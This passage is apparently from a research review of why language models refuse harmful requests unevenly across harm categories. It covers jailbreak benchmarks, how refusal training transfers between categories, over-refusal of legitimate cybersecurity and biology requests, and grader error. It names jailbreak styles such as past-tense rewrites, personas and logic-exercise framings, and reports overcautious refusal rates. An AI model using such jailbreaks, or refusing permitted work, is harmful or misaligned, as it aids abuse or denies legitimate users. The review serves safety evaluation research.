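Transfer can also fail within what most benchmarks treat as a single category. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios et al., 2026) tested whether models protect different minority groups equally well. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 English and Portuguese prompts designed to extract hate speech against 16 groups. A language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement, a setting such as history or science fiction, and one of four jailbreak strategies. Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language that covers it, so sampling noise is small.

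Brito and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models and collected 615,454 responses. They measured the defence rate, which is the share of attacks that fail. Three language models judged whether each attack had worked, and the majority verdict matched that of human annotators on 90.5 per cent of a sample of 2,112 responses.

Within a single model, defence rates differed by up to 42 per cent between groups. The largest models defended Black people at a rate at least 15 points above their own average, but physically disabled people at a rate 7 to 20 points below it. They protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. The ranking was similar in Portuguese, but the differences were smaller. The lead for Black people shrank from 12.3 points to 4.9, and the deficit for disabled people from 8.1 points to 4.1.

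The type of attack mattered at least as much as the target, while the setting made hardly any difference. Averaged over all models, the defence rate in English was about 39 per cent against prompts in disguised formats or less common languages, but 7 per cent against prompts that presented the hateful claim as an exercise in logic.

The disparity between groups also grew with model size. The average defence rate rose from 2 per cent in the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16 per cent in the one with 32 billion, and the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. The larger model stopped 31 per cent of attacks on Black people, but only 7 per cent of those on people with mental disabilities and 8 per cent of those on people with physical disabilities.

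Brito and colleagues conclude that larger models use their extra capacity mainly to protect prominent groups. However, part of the increase in disparity between groups arises because the smaller model failed against almost every attack, which left little room for differences. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The disparity in the larger model is real, but the smaller model is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of size. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had a defence rate of 36 per cent, more than twice that of the large Qwen model, and a slightly smaller spread between groups, so differences in training could easily matter more than size.

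Brito and colleagues infer from the uneven protection that models memorise safeguards for particular groups instead of learning a general notion of harm. Deniz and colleagues interpret their uneven category scores similarly, as a sign that models memorise familiar risk patterns. But a model with a general notion of harm could also score unevenly if hateful statements about some groups were milder or harder to spot. MiJaBench uses different statements for each group, so such differences could explain part of the disparity. They probably can't explain all of it, because the Portuguese statements came from a separate collection and produced a similar ranking.

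Memorising alone does not easily explain the results of the researchers' training experiment. They used DPO on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with Gemini's refusals as the preferred answers and Llama's own harmful replies as the rejected ones. They left every prompt about Native Americans out of training, then attacked the trained model with those roughly 2,000 prompts. The defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a separate run, they left out the attacks that used an exercise in logic, and the defence rate against those rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

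If models could learn protection only group by group, training on other groups should have done little to protect Native Americans. One way to reconcile the results is that a model trained on a few prominent groups may learn to react to their names, while one trained on many groups is more likely to learn what the attacks have in common. That would support the causal claim, because the unequal protection would come from the choice of training data.

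The model may also have learned to recognise the style of the prompts. The held-out prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts and used the same settings and jailbreak strategies. The model also improved against a strategy it hadn't seen in training, which suggests that style isn't the whole explanation, although the generator and settings were still the same.

A more serious problem is that the experiment had no harmless control prompts, a limitation that Brito and colleagues acknowledge. If the model had simply begun to refuse 60 per cent of the requests it used to answer, harmful or not, the defence rate would also have risen from 0.32 to 0.73. The political study makes this a realistic possibility. Even if the model did learn to recognise hatred of an unseen group, the result might not extend to less similar categories, because hatred of one minority has much more in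 common with hatred of another than fraud has with biological weapons.

### Leaving out a whole kind of harm

The clearest test of premise 4 comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. Some of these models can point to something in a picture by returning coordinates, which a robot or another program can act on. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, assembled 15,401 harmful requests about pictures and posed each one twice, once asking for an answer in words and once for a point or a box. The requests cover direct harm, such as finding a place to take drugs unnoticed; social bias, such as picking out a supposed drug user by appearance; and physical danger around robots.

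All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused less often when requests were posed as pointing tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0 per cent of the direct-harm requests when they were posed in words but only 9.7 per cent when they were posed as pointing tasks.

The researchers then fine-tuned this model on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests with proper answers and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Refusal of harmful pointing requests rose in every category they measured. Refusal rates across the 15 categories of direct harm ranged from 0 to 33 per cent before this training and from 94 to 100 per cent after it. Across the nine categories of bias, the range rose from 10–31 per cent to 87–98 per cent. Only 70 of the training refusals concerned direct harm, or fewer than five per category if evenly spread. Such large gains from so few examples would be hard to explain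 without transfer between the categories.

Further runs left out one kind of harm, along with its harmless examples. The table gives the share of harmful pointing requests that the model refused. None of the training sets included robot safety.

| Training data | Direct harm | Social bias | Robot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm only | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
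| Social bias only | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

The model trained only on bias refused direct-harm requests selectively, rejecting 78.5 per cent of the harmful ones but only 4.0 per cent of harmless requests from the same source. Its separation on direct harm rose from 1.0 to 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on direct harm. But training on either domain alone raised refusals on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look suspicious, from 15.3 to 26.3 per cent.

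Training on a category's own examples still reduced failures to refuse. The model answered 6.5 per cent of direct-harm requests after training on direct harm and 21.5 per cent after training on bias. For bias requests, the rates were 9.3 per cent with bias examples and 26.6 per cent without them. Leaving the category out roughly tripled the failures in both cases, even though transfer had already prevented most failures. This supports premise 4, but the estimate comes from one run per training set, the sets differed in size, and the requests involved no jailbreaks.

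How much refusal carries over also depends on which two categories are involved. Training on direct harm raised refusal on robot safety to 82.9 per cent, while training on bias raised it only to 25.6 per cent. This makes sense because a request to injure someone with a robot has more in common with other violent requests than with stereotyping. Adding bias examples to the direct-harm examples lowered the robot-safety result to 68.9 per cent, so more variety in the training data doesn't always improve transfer to a new domain.

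The transfer may depend largely on the model's existing ability to recognise harm. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B refused most direct-harm requests when answering in words, so the training may mainly have taught it to apply that ability when pointing. Another model in the study, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its written reasoning supported refusal for 64.5 per cent of the bias requests, but it still pointed to a target for more than 99 per cent of them.

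The robot-safety results fit this explanation:

| Target of the harm | Refused in words before training | Refused to point before training | Refused to point after training on both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.7% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Robots | 28.2% | 5.1% | 59.0% |
| Property | 40.0% | 6.0% | 64.0% |

Refusal carried over most fully to requests that the model already treated as harmful in conversation. It also improved for requests involving robots or property, but the robot-safety test has no harmless requests for comparison, so some of the improvement on that test could be general caution.

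Even between text and pointing requests, refusal didn't always carry over. When the researchers trained the model with only text refusals, it refused at most 3.0 per cent of harmful pointing requests in any domain, fewer than before training, although its refusal of direct-harm requests in text rose from 78.0 to 86.5 per cent. That run included just 20 refusals alongside all 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks, which may have taught the model to always answer a request for coordinates with coordinates. Training with only pointing refusals improved refusal in both forms, but over-refusal on MOSSBench reached 55.0 per cent.

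Harmless examples were again essential. When trained without the 1,400 harmless requests, the model refused nearly every harmful pointing request, but it also refused all the harmless ones in the bias domain and 91.3 per cent of the harmless requests on MOSSBench.

### Variety in topic, wording and attack style

Transfer may also depend on how varied the training examples are. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) generated harmful prompts in 14 domains, paired them with safe answers and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. They then varied the topic, wording and attack style of the training prompts separately. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o mini gave the response the highest of five harm ratings.

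To test transfer across topics, they compared training on only the first two of 14 domains, violent and non-violent crime, with training on all 14. Both versions were safer than the original model. The version trained on two domains did somewhat better on those two and worse on the others than the version trained on all 14, as one would expect if transfer is real but incomplete. Non-violent crime is a broad domain that includes fraud, drugs and hacking, so a narrower training set might have transferred less.

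To reduce the variety of wording, Wu and colleagues either rewrote the prompts in simpler vocabulary or selected prompts that closely resembled one another. Each training set had 3,000 examples. The attack success rates were:

| Training data | HarmBench | AdvBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 31% | 25% |
| Simpler wording | 20% | 27% | 17% |
| Similar prompts | 18% | 23% | 20% |
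| Varied wording | 13% | 14% | 14% |

On HarmBench, the less varied examples achieved almost nothing. This fits the idea that near-copies add little to the effective number of examples.

The sharpest failure of transfer was between attack styles. Wu and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests that were all rewritten in the past tense, a known jailbreak, then tested it on AdvBench prompts that told it to adopt a persona. The attack success rate was 49 per cent, compared with 44 per cent before training. When the training set contained the same underlying requests in a mixture of attack styles, including personas, the rate fell to 9 per cent.

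These comparisons used only harmful prompts, so some of the apparent gains could again come from general caution. Covering types of harm more evenly also doesn't guarantee a better result. Wu and colleagues compared their TRIDENT data with six existing datasets, again using 3,000 examples from each, and sorted the prompts into 100 types of harmful intent. AttaQ was the least even, with an entropy of 5.08 bits, equivalent to about 34 equally full types, while TRIDENT had 6.21 bits, equivalent to about 74. Yet attacks succeeded slightly less often against the model trained on AttaQ than against the one trained on TRIDENT on both HarmBench (1 per cent against 2) and StrongREJECT (7 per cent against 9). They succeeded much more often on XSTest's harmful prompts in the past tense (16 per cent against 3).

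### Shared and separate parts inside the model

Studies of models' internal workings help explain why transfer is strong in some cases and incomplete in others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models need to write harmful answers. They scored each weight by its contribution to such answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. After they zeroed about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion), the models produced far less harmful content, even under strong jailbreaks, and kept most of their other abilities.

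Many of these weights contribute to several kinds of harmful output. Removing the weights that the researchers had identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the source category and the test category, so overlapping examples don't explain the result. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

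Safety training seems to help create this separation between harmful and ordinary output. Orgad and colleagues found it mainly in safety-trained models, and it grew clearer after preference optimisation in successive versions of one open model. If training in one category changes weights that many categories share, it could reduce harmful answers in all of them.

Recognising harm is a different ability, since the models could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous after the change. They also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, so changing the shared weights can affect neighbouring topics. Orgad and colleagues stress that they found a necessary part of the mechanism, not all of it.

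The recognition of harm has both a shared part and parts specific to each category. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in intent, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. The average difference between the model's internal activity on the harmful and harmless prompts gives a vector $v_c$ for category $c$. Pairs from all categories together give a general harm vector $v_g$. Subtracting the part of $v_c$ that points in the general direction leaves the category's own signal:

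$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. Park and colleagues added this signal to the model's activity on harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm.

The signals for hate and adult content made harmless instructions seem harmful most often in all three models. The signals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. This suggests that the signals in the last group mostly represent the topic, and that the model relies on the general signal to recognise harm in those categories. If so, training on other categories should help more with fraud than with hate speech, which a training experiment could test.

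The order of the categories was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. Because the models came from three developers, one company's training allocation is unlikely to explain the similarity. Similar source text, similar safety data or the nature of the harms could.

Judging a request harmful and refusing it didn't always go together. The hate signal raised the share of harmless instructions the Qwen model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0 per cent of them. The illegal-activity signal raised that share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1 per cent. Each test used about 100 instructions, so those rates amount to roughly one refusal and seven, and the gap in judgements is more reliable than the gap in refusals.

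Training examples also shape the act of refusing itself. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the internal direction associated with refusal in a small open model to the model's training examples, especially refusals that begin with the same words. Refusals of scam and weapon requests can open with the same apology, so examples from either category can strengthen much the same response.

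Refusal carries over easily to new categories, sometimes even to harmless requests, but the ability to recognize harm transfers less reliably. It transferred best when the new category resembled the old one or when the model could already identify the request as dangerous. It may fail when recognizing the danger requires specialist knowledge, as with an innocent-looking question about ordering DNA.

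## Causes of uneven refusal other than training allocation

Refusal training transfers only partly between harm categories, so neglecting a category could leave its refusals weaker. But refusals could be uneven even if developers trained every category equally. Premise 5 of the causal claim is that rival causes don't account for the differences. Some of these causes do weaken refusals in a category, while others only distort how refusals are measured.

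### Legitimate requests that look harmful

Benign neighbours are legitimate requests that closely resemble a category's harmful requests. When a category has many benign neighbours, strict refusal turns away many legitimate users, which gives developers a reason to be lenient.

In cybersecurity, legitimate requests can closely resemble harmful ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening, which means closing off a system's weak points, and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware. They refused none about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

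The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent of the rest. These rates imply that only about 5 per cent of the requests contained such terms, so keywords can't account for most of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given a refused request and an accepted one, a program that used a numerical representation of the whole request rated the refused one as more likely to be refused 83 per cent of the time. A program that used only these terms and any claims of authorisation did so 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

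The models refused more often when users claimed authorisation, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders). They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that made such a claim, and 13.7 per cent after the researchers removed it. Attackers often make false claims of this kind, so the models may have learned to distrust them.

The models date from 2024, and the automatic count treated vague advice as refusal, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study measures how much strictness hinders defenders, but it included no harmful requests, so it can't show how well the refusals withstand attackers.

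AISI suggested that misuse with few benign applications may be easier to defend against, which could explain why models refuse harmful requests more reliably in biology than in other areas. But biology also has benign requests that resemble harmful ones, and some developers' models refuse them anyway. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), Anthropic's models refused essentially all dual-use biology prompts and nearly all borderline ones. Even for work on harmless human proteins, refusal rates ranged from 10.1 per cent for predicting a protein's structure to 100 per cent for making a protein more stable. So a shortage of similar benign requests can't fully explain strict refusals in biology. Strict refusals there might still lose a company little business if biologists are a small share of its customers.

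### Equal training with unequal results

A thought experiment shows how much harmless lookalikes could affect refusal. Suppose a developer gives chemical weapons and hacking identical safety data, and the model becomes equally good at recognising harm in both. In the signal-detection calculation used earlier for political training, the separation $d$ between harmful and harmless requests is 3 in each category. For every harmful request, there is one harmless lookalike in chemistry and 100 in hacking.

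The developer thinks that answering one harmful request is as bad as refusing ten harmless ones, and sets the strictness of each category to minimise the total cost. If the danger scores of harmless requests centre on 0 and those of harmful requests on $d$, the best threshold for refusing is

$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{B}{10}$$

where $B$ is the number of harmless lookalikes per harmful request.

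| | Chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless lookalikes per harmful request | 1 | 100 |
| Best threshold | 0.73 | 2.27 |
| Harmful requests answered | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| Harmless lookalikes refused | 23.2% | 1.2% |

The model fails on harmful hacking requests twenty times as often, although the training data and the ability to recognise harm are the same.

Training allocation can be partly an effect of the conditions that make refusal easy. Suppose a developer has money for more safety work and spends it on chemistry, because stricter refusals there annoy few customers. An outsider who saw a large allocation alongside strong refusals might conclude that the spending made refusals stronger in chemistry than in other areas, when that gap already existed and helped to attract the spending.

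Testing a model on both harmful and harmless requests helps to tell these causes apart. If the developer relaxed refusals to avoid blocking similar but harmless requests, the model's threshold for refusing will be higher, but it will separate harmful from harmless requests equally well. If the model saw too few examples to recognise the harm, it should separate them less well. The distinction isn't perfect, because training on many refusals can also lower the threshold, as the political training did.

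### Policies that permit part of a category

A model can also seem to refuse unreliably in one category because its developer allows some of what the test counts as harmful. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of cybersecurity work, avoids this by using several refusal policies instead of a single correct threshold. Under all of them, a model should help to analyse a vulnerability and refuse to build a working exploit. The policies can differ on the steps in between, such as writing a proof of concept to show that a flaw is real.

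There are reasonable arguments for both strictness and leniency about those steps. Defenders use proofs of concept to check their systems, but attackers can use them to develop exploits. For one group of vulnerabilities, a DeepSeek model produced working exploits in 15 of 27 cases without a proof of concept and in 26 of 27 with one.

Policy differences may also explain a pattern in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Without jailbreaks, the tested systems gave unsafe responses to 1.56 per cent of requests about violent crime, 17.71 per cent of those about hate and 20.31 per cent of those about sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates were much closer together, ranging from 14.78 per cent for child sexual exploitation to 22.66 per cent for intellectual property. The rate for violent crime rose by about 15 points, while the rate for sexual content can't have risen by more than 2.4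 points.

If developers permit some sexual content, their systems will provide it when asked directly, and a jailbreak adds little. A shortage of training examples would more plausibly show up under attack, because refusing disguised requests probably depends more on training examples from the same category. These results therefore fit the policy explanation better. However, they are averages over many systems and attacks, and a strong jailbreak might override refusals in every category, regardless of how much training each received.

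Grading the same answers by both the benchmark's rules and the developer's written policy directly tests whether the policy causes a gap in refusal. Any gap that disappears under the developer's policy comes from the policy. Training methods can also create differences. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers. Both had the same architecture and the same amount of safety training, so the amount of training can't explain a difference between them in any category.

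### What a model learns before safety training

A model's first stage of training, on general text, may make it more inclined to refuse some harms than others. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared chat models with their base models, which have had only this first stage. The internal pattern associated with refusal already responded to harmful prompts in the base models, so safety training seems to use an existing distinction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that base models also refuse some harmful instructions.

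A small change to the start of an answer can affect whether a model gives a harmful response. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base version of the open model Olmo gave harmful responses to 42.4 per cent of unsafe requests when its answer began with "Okay", but to 0.2 per cent when line breaks came before the "Okay". When the answer began with an apology, the model refused harmless requests as well.

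Changing the general text that a base model is trained on can also make it safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to this stage of training, and the attack success rate on the base model fell from 9.89 to 1.01 per cent.

These results are about refusal in general, but the same mechanism could produce differences between categories. People who write about child abuse nearly always condemn it, while many who write about pirated films don't. A model could learn both attitudes from this writing, and so refuse requests about child abuse more reliably.

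To test this explanation, researchers could measure refusals by category in the base model and again after safety training. Allocation in safety training can't have caused a difference that already existed in the base model, but it could explain why the gap grows afterwards or why the ranking of categories changes. The two causes are harder to separate when a developer filters or rewrites the general text for selected harms, since that also divides effort among categories.

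### Harms that a model treats as graver

Models may refuse more firmly when they judge the possible harm to be worse. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by having models make business decisions. In one scenario, a model runs the harvest on a large farm. It can work faster and injure some field workers, or keep them safe and lose part of the crop to an approaching storm.

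Twenty-five people rated a sample of the scenarios on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option serving the business goal was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. The average was 2.12 for small injuries and 2.31 for eviction, but 3.54 for fraud and 3.75 for loneliness. Simhi and colleagues used these averages to divide the scenarios into groups with high and low perceived harm. The models avoided harm more often in the high-harm group.

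This supports the idea that perceived severity matters, with some reservations. Each type of harm had only 11 to 19 ratings, and raters disagreed widely. The two groups of scenarios also differed in type of harm and industry. Developers might train models more thoroughly against physical injury than against loneliness, in which case training allocation would predict the same result. Choosing a business plan is also a different task from refusing a request.

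A model can recognise that an option is harmful and still choose it. When asked to rate the scenarios, Qwen3-8B gave the harmful options an average of 1.07, harsher than people's 2.14, yet it chose the safe option only 7 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 rated them less harshly, at 2.99, and chose the safe option 96 per cent of the time. Perceived severity may help to explain differences between categories within a model, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two models.

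*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) used the same task in every category. It showed 18 models harmful instructions as images of text, 100 for each of 12 categories, and asked them to describe each image. Self-harm and child sexual exploitation drew the strongest refusals from nearly all model families. For the GPT-5 family, the paper reports refusal rates of 25 per cent for self-harm, 7 per cent for child sexual exploitation and close to zero for privacy and intellectual property. These appear to be the figures for GPT-5 itself, which refused about 34 of the 1,200 images.

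Since the request was always the same harmless one, the differences must come from how the models react to the subject. Ren and colleagues think the models have learned to be disproportionately cautious about sensitive subjects. But their count of refusals includes answers that describe the image and add a warning, which make up about 26 of GPT-5's 34 refusals. A policy of responding carefully to signs of self-harm would produce such answers even if the model were not disproportionately cautious about the subject.

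One way to isolate the effect of perceived severity is to compare requests that a model rates as equally harmful. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) collects the necessary data by asking a model to rate the harm of a request, then sending the request again in a fresh conversation and recording whether the model refuses. It covers 300 requests, plus two paraphrases of each, on ten topics and at five levels of harm. If the model refused fraud and weapons requests with the same rating equally reliably, perceived severity could account for the gap between those topics.

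Even that would not rule out training allocation, because safety training may have taught the model which harms to consider serious. Matching requests by the model's own ratings of severity would then remove part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure. Ratings from people or from the base model would be safer.

### Prompts that are harder to refuse

A category can have a high attack success rate just because its test prompts are subtler. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across types of harm, and often don't try. An open request for a bomb recipe and a subtle request for a misleading investment leaflet test different things, even if each is a fair example of its category.

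*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) used five questions in each of 14 categories. Even after averaging over all models and attacks, the typical margin of error was about 13 points either way, so only the differences between the most and least vulnerable categories were statistically reliable.

Larger tests can also rank models differently. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared how different benchmarks rank models within the same harm category. In three categories, including physical and economic harm, the ranking depended more on the benchmark than on the category. Two tests of "economic harm" may therefore measure rather different abilities.

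Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to estimate how difficult each prompt is. In its usual form, the probability that model $m$ handles prompt $j$ safely is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty and $a_j$ says how sharply the prompt distinguishes strong models from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimated these quantities for 5,067 prompts from eight benchmarks, using answers from up to 192 models. A tester could use such estimates to choose equally difficult prompts for each category.

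However, the difficulty estimates come from the models' own failures. If every developer neglected fraud, most models would fail on fraud prompts, and the method would class those prompts as difficult. Matching categories by difficulty would then hide the effect of the neglect. The method can show that one model is weaker on fraud than others, but not that the whole industry is weak on it. To test for that, researchers would have to match prompts on features that don't depend on models' answers, such as length, directness and the amount of detail requested.

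### Graders that make more mistakes in some categories

Automatic graders may miss some kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had several language models judge whether requests were safe. Each model classed fewer than 10 per cent of the requests about violence as safe, but most classed the majority of requests about operational misuse as safe. A grader that classes a request as safe will probably be lenient about the answer too.

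If $s$ is the true share of harmful answers, and a grader misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share it reports is

$$o = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

Timm and colleagues found that the grader missed 33 per cent of successful attacks in biology and 11 per cent in cyber. If half of all attacks succeeded in each category and the grader never raised a false alarm, the measured success rates would be about 34 and 45 per cent, an 11-point gap between two equally weak categories.

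Solving for $s$ corrects the error if people have checked enough answers in each category. Timm and colleagues had only 600 labelled responses in total, so the corrected biology figure in this example could be anywhere from about 44 to 62 per cent.

### How papers arrive at training data as the cause

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* calls gaps in safety data the "most parsimonious hypothesis" for why models protect demographic groups unequally, because models from several developers share a weakness towards attacks on disabled people. Its audit can't verify that these gaps are the cause.

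The audit's own results are poor evidence for the shared weakness. On ToxiGen, a large collection of statements about 13 groups, the Indian model Airavata was the only model in which a disability group had the highest rate of harmful answers without a tie. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two disability groups had the lowest rates. Brito and colleagues found weak protection for disabled people under jailbreaks, so the pattern may still be real.

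The grading adds further doubt, because two automatic judges agreed closely about over-refusal but not about harmful answers (correlation 0.356). One judge put the rate of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B at 0.11 per cent and the other put it at 1.12 per cent. The first judge's rates for that model ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 per cent across the 13 groups, a much smaller difference than the one between the two judges.

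Even a consistent pattern across developers could have causes other than safety data. The models learned from similar public text and faced the same prompts and judges, any of which could make them all appear weak on the same kinds of request. The audit also found that models from one family behave alike across generations, and attributes this to training after pretraining. But models in a family may also have similar pretraining text and follow the same company policy.

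Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) make a similar guess about malware in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*. They gave 29 models 320 requests for malicious code, both plainly worded and rewritten with 11 jailbreak methods. Scores ranged from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, working code. Requests for programs that steal information averaged 1.82, while requests for programs that download and spread malware averaged 0.79, and the pattern was similar across models. They suggest, without testing either idea, that some kinds of malware may be more common in the training data, or that some companies' safeguards may be stricter about certain kinds.

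Resemblance to harmless requests would explain the result at least as well as training allocation. One of the information-theft types is a program that tracks hardware use, which sounds much like ordinary monitoring software. The scoring could contribute too, because even a model that tries to help with everything will score lower on programs that are harder to write. Wording also matters, since the models refused 67 per cent of detailed requests and 47 per cent of rough ones. If one type of malware had a larger share of rough requests, its refusal rate would be lower for that reason alone.

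Neither paper measured how much safety data the models had for each group or type of malware, so neither shows whether the weak categories had less. Even if they did, that correlation wouldn't establish the cause, as the thought experiment about chemistry and hacking shows.

### Changing one category's share of the data

A training experiment could show how far training allocation explains uneven refusal in a given model. Researchers would fix the total number of safety examples, say at 10,000, and vary how many concern fraud. The rest would come from other harm categories in constant proportions. The harmless examples, training recipe and number of training steps would stay the same.

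Comparing models trained on different amounts of fraud data controls for most other causes of uneven refusal. The policy, the pretraining, the test prompts and the harmless requests that resemble fraud are the same whether a model trained on 100 fraud examples or 3,000. These factors can raise the measured failure rate for fraud at every amount, but they can't make it fall as fraud's share of the data rises. Grading is a partial exception, because more training could change the style of the answers and affect how they are graded, so people should check a sample of the grades at each amount.

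The error law from Rolf and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect. With a fixed total, only the term for a category's own data changes. If its exponent is 0.5, that part of the error would be:

| Fraud examples out of 10,000 | Own-data coefficient of 2 | Own-data coefficient of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 2% |
| 300 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Any reasonable test would detect the 16-point fall in the middle column. The fall of less than 2 points in the right column would take thousands of prompts to confirm, and would mean that the share of examples hardly matters for a model like this one. Testing several shares is better than testing two because it shows whether the benefit levels off.

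Each level also needs several training runs with different random seeds. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives two results for identical settings, which differed by 8 points in harmfulness before an attack and by 20 points in refusal after it. With only ten test prompts, the 20-point difference came from two responses. If results from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points, five runs per level would estimate the difference between two levels to within about 5 points.

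The test set should match harmful requests with harmless ones, as *Safety for Whom?*, the study of political manipulation, does for both clear and borderline cases. To keep the pressure equal, every version of the model should face the same attacks with the same number of tries.

Repeating the experiment with hacking, where many harmless requests resemble harmful ones, would show whether extra examples help less there. Training with five different numbers of examples from each category, including zero, and five seeds for each number would take 50 runs across the two categories.

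Some published experiments have parts of this design. Alloula and colleagues varied a subgroup's share in ten-point steps and kept the total amount of data fixed, but they used X-rays, skin images and online comments. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports six training runs, one at each level, in which general data made up from 10 to 60 per cent of the mix. These runs varied the share of general data rather than a harm category. The 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful examples stayed fixed, so the total must have more than doubled between the lowest and highest levels.

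*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) studies a more closely related question. It trained models on 20, 50 or 100 safe examples in each of four harm categories and published safety scores by category. But it increased the number of examples in all four categories together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one category. Scores in other categories moved in both directions. In one version of the model, the score for physical harm rose from 80.0 to 87.8 as the training set grew, while the score for violence fell from 87.0 to 79.0. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of this was transfer and how much was chance.

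Shayegani and colleagues left one kind of harm out of some training runs, and the results are the best causal evidence so far that a category's own examples matter. But they compared having those examples with having none, whereas the causal claim is mostly about categories that receive some training but less than others. Brito and colleagues' run without one minority group has the same limitation.

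Even the full experiment would measure only the effect of training examples. Expert testing and external classifiers would need experiments of their own.

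## How to weight categories by severity and frequency

Training a model on different amounts of fraud data can show how much each amount improves its refusals, but choosing the best amount also requires knowing how much harm each kind of mistake does. Decision theory has a simple rule for a single request, and the same reasoning gives a weight for each harm category and a way to divide a training budget.

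### When to refuse a single request

A model can make two kinds of mistake with a request. It can refuse a legitimate one, at a cost $C_r$, or answer a harmful one, at a cost $C_a$. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. If $P$ is the probability that the request is harmful, refusing costs $(1-P)\,C_r$ on average and answering costs $P\,C_a$, so the model should refuse when

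$$P \ge \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_a}$$

If answering a harmful request is 9 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one, the model should refuse when the probability that the person means harm is above 0.1. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.001. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 people who ask a certain question about growing bacteria mean harm. The model should answer all of them if the ratio is 9, but refuse all of them if it is 999, including the 998 with good reasons to ask. The earlier thought experiment about chemical weapons and hacking used the same rule with a ratio of 10.

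The severity of a mistake can also differ between requests of the same kind. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank gains 20 dollars by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses 20 dollars by refusing an honest one. If it approves the payment, it earns 2 per cent of the amount if the payment is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should refuse a payment of 100 dollars when the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, but a payment of 10,000 dollars when the chance is above about 2 per cent.

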